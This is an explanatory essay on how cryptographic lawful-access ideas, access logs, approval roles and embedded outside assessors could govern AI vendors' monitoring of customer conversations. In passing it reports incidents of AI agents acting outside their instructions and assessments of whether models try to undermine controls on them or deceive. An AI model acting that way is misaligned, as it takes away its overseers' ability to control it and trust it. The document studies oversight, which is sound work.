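Charles Wright and Mayank Varia's 2018 paper *Crypto Crumple Zones* proposes limiting government access to encrypted messages by making it expensive. Devices would deliberately make each message's key just weak enough for a government to find with an enormous amount of computation. No agency would hold a master key that a thief could steal. Wright discussed the proposal on CyberWire's podcast *Research Saturday* (2018).

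If, for illustration, each message cost $10,000 to open, investigators could read 100 messages in a murder case for $1 million, but reading a million people's messages would cost at least $10 billion. The expense would force the police to choose their targets, as the high cost of wiretaps does. However, anyone with enough money, including a foreign government, could open messages without involving a judge. Messages also become cheaper to open as computers improve. If the cost of computation halved every two years, a recorded message that cost $10,000 to open today would cost about $310 in ten years.

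Charging per message is a poor fit for AI monitoring. A detector has to read everything, so even a cent per conversation would add up, yet that price wouldn't deter a rival willing to pay $10,000 for a bank's merger terms. Limiting how many conversations people may open each day would restrain bulk reading at much lower cost.

Bellare and Rivest's *Translucent Cryptography* (1996) offered a compromise in the dispute over Clipper. The government would be able to read each message only with some probability p, chosen by Congress. For p = 0.4, the government could publish five public keys while holding the private keys to only two. A mathematical relationship between the keys would prevent it from secretly holding more. The sender's device would encrypt a copy of the message key with one of the five, chosen at random, without knowing whether the government could decrypt it. The recipient's device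 could verify that the copy was genuine, which Clipper's chip could not do. Bellare and Rivest acknowledge that two accomplices could still defeat the scheme by encrypting their messages a second time.

A single message would have a 60 percent chance of staying private. But the chance that all ten messages stay private is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so the government would have a 99.4 percent chance of reading at least one if the device makes a new random choice for each message. If the device used the same government key for all ten, the government could read either all of them or none, and its chance of reading them would be 40 percent.

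OpenAI's sampling of requests has a similar effect, although the vendor's system makes the selection. Someone who sends more requests is more likely to have at least one selected, whether they are a thief or an analyst who uses the model a lot. Random sampling therefore limits how much text a vendor collects, but it does not direct attention towards people who deserve suspicion, as a warrant is meant to.

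### Who approves, and what counts as a warrant

In the system that Frankle and colleagues designed, the police make a request, a judge approves it and a company holds the data. An AI vendor that stores its customers' conversations can fill all three roles, since it decides what is suspicious, approves the review and already has the text. To apply the research to AI monitoring, vendors and customers would have to divide these roles. The right person to approve a request depends on who is under suspicion.

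| Situation | Who could approve access | When the customer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen login | The customer's security officer | Immediately |
| The customer's management is under suspicion | An independent person named in the contract | After a fixed delay, such as 60 days |
| The police want conversations | A court | When the seal expires |
| The vendor wants to change the detector | The customer, or reviewers it trusts | Before the change takes effect |

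A warrant for a person to read stored text could be a signed request that names the alert, the account, the period, the reason and an expiry date. The alert should be reliable enough to justify the intrusion, so an approver needs to know how often the detector's alerts are false. Few judges would authorise a search based on alerts that were false 99 times in 100, as in the earlier example of a detector that checked each session separately.

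The detector cannot have a warrant in this sense, because it searches everyone. The nearest substitute is a public log entry for each new version, listing the categories it searches for. If the vendor added "labour disputes" to a list that had contained only weapons and cyberattacks, customers would see the change before the new version could search their records. The entry would not reveal whether the classifier also searched for something unlisted.

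Someone also has to check the log. A bank can check entries about its own account by asking whether its security officer approved them. Other people would see only commitments and totals, but if the number of conversations read by a vendor's staff rose from 200 a month to 5,000, journalists and customers could ask why. Vendors that did not want to reveal their own figures could add them up the way the judges did and publish an industry total.

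A defence ministry might object to publishing any entry, because its timing could hint at an operation. The operator could publish entries in monthly batches or mix in dummy ones, though dummies would make the totals less informative.

A log restricts a vendor's access only if the vendor can't decrypt the text without creating an entry. Customer-held keys or enclaves could enforce this. On ordinary servers, the vendor has both the text and the keys, so the log is complete only if the vendor chooses to record every access.

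### The logs that vendors offer now

Business customers can already obtain Anthropic's log of staff access and the cloud provider's log of key use, both described earlier, but neither is public. Anthropic writes the access log, so customers have to trust that it is complete. Anthropic cannot leave anything out of the key log, but that log does not show which conversation a person read.

The two records are more useful together than either is alone. If the access log shows that someone opened a stored conversation on a day with no activity in the key log, the customer can ask where the readable copy came from. But key activity with no matching entry in the access log is weak evidence of unrecorded access, because automated systems use the key all the time for legitimate purposes.

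Vendors could make their access logs more trustworthy with little effort by publishing the root of a hash tree of the entries every day. Each customer would receive its own entries with inclusion proofs, and the vendor could not later remove or backdate an entry without detection. The vendor could still fail to record a viewing, and finding the omission would require someone inside the company to compare the access log with the storage system's records.

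### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies gave outsiders access in late 2026. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in a few categories, including customer data. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified.

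A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment and can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board if it disagrees with the company. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

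Critics say OpenAI's programme is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

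For private deployments, the more important limit is what the assessments cover. OpenAI says the first ones focus on "models during training and internal use", so they examine how its models behave inside the company, not how it monitors customers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, similarly recommends starting with the monitoring of a company's internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. METR's role at Anthropic is broader because it covers the company's safety practices as well as its models. That could include customer monitoring, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention it.

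These priorities make sense because the programmes followed a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. But assessors who already have passes, laptops and security approval could also check customer monitoring with little extra preparation. They could compare the access log with the storage system's own records, run the detector on invented conversations to measure its false alarms, and check that its categories match the published list. They could also read the stated reasons for a random sample of viewings. If one viewing in a hundred was improper, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one improper viewing.

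Assessors could do most of these checks without reading customers' text, which matters because each additional reader could leak it. Redacting customer data would not be a serious obstacle either, as long as the assessors could publish totals.

Under Apollo's terms, if a reviewer at OpenAI told Apollo about an unrecorded viewing, Apollo could publish this only if it confirmed it independently or OpenAI formally attested to it, though Apollo could reveal that OpenAI had declined to attest. An assessor of customer monitoring would also need continuing access, since a vendor could change its detector the day after a six-week visit ended. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months.

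### What a log cannot prevent

The seven objections to built-in access do not all concern secrecy, so a public log helps with only some of them.

| Objection | Effect of a public log and required approval |
|---|---|
| Concentrated target | Small. The stored text remains as attractive to thieves as before. |
| Added complexity | Worse. The log, the proofs and the approval process can all fail. |
| Keeping what should be deleted | None. Someone still has to keep the text. |
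| Compelled access | Partial. A secret order becomes harder to carry out, but an open one does not. |
| Widening scope | Large. New categories and rising totals become visible. |
| Evasion by substitution | None. Attackers can still use open-weight models. |
| Secrecy that prevents testing | Large. Outsiders can check the rules and the totals, though not the text. |

Logging an order does not make it just. If a country passed a law requiring vendors to report users who discussed a banned religion, a judge could approve each request, the vendor could record it correctly, and every proof would be valid. Opponents of the law could use the log to show how often the authorities invoked it. But a government could forbid the vendor to publish entries, as Britain forbade Apple to discuss its notice. If the key service did not work without an entry, the government would have to order a change to the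 software, which customers might notice.

Someone who checks the log every morning may learn of a theft only after the data is gone. In the earlier example, the bank's 30-day record takes up 150 gigabytes, which an intruder with a fast connection of one gigabit per second could copy in 20 minutes.

A daily limit would help against an intruder who took over a reviewer's account. If the key service opened no more than 50 conversations a day for human reviewers, copying all three million would take more than 160 years. The detector cannot work under such a limit because it has to search the whole record. An intruder who controlled the detector would avoid the limit, and the log would show only the usual automated search.
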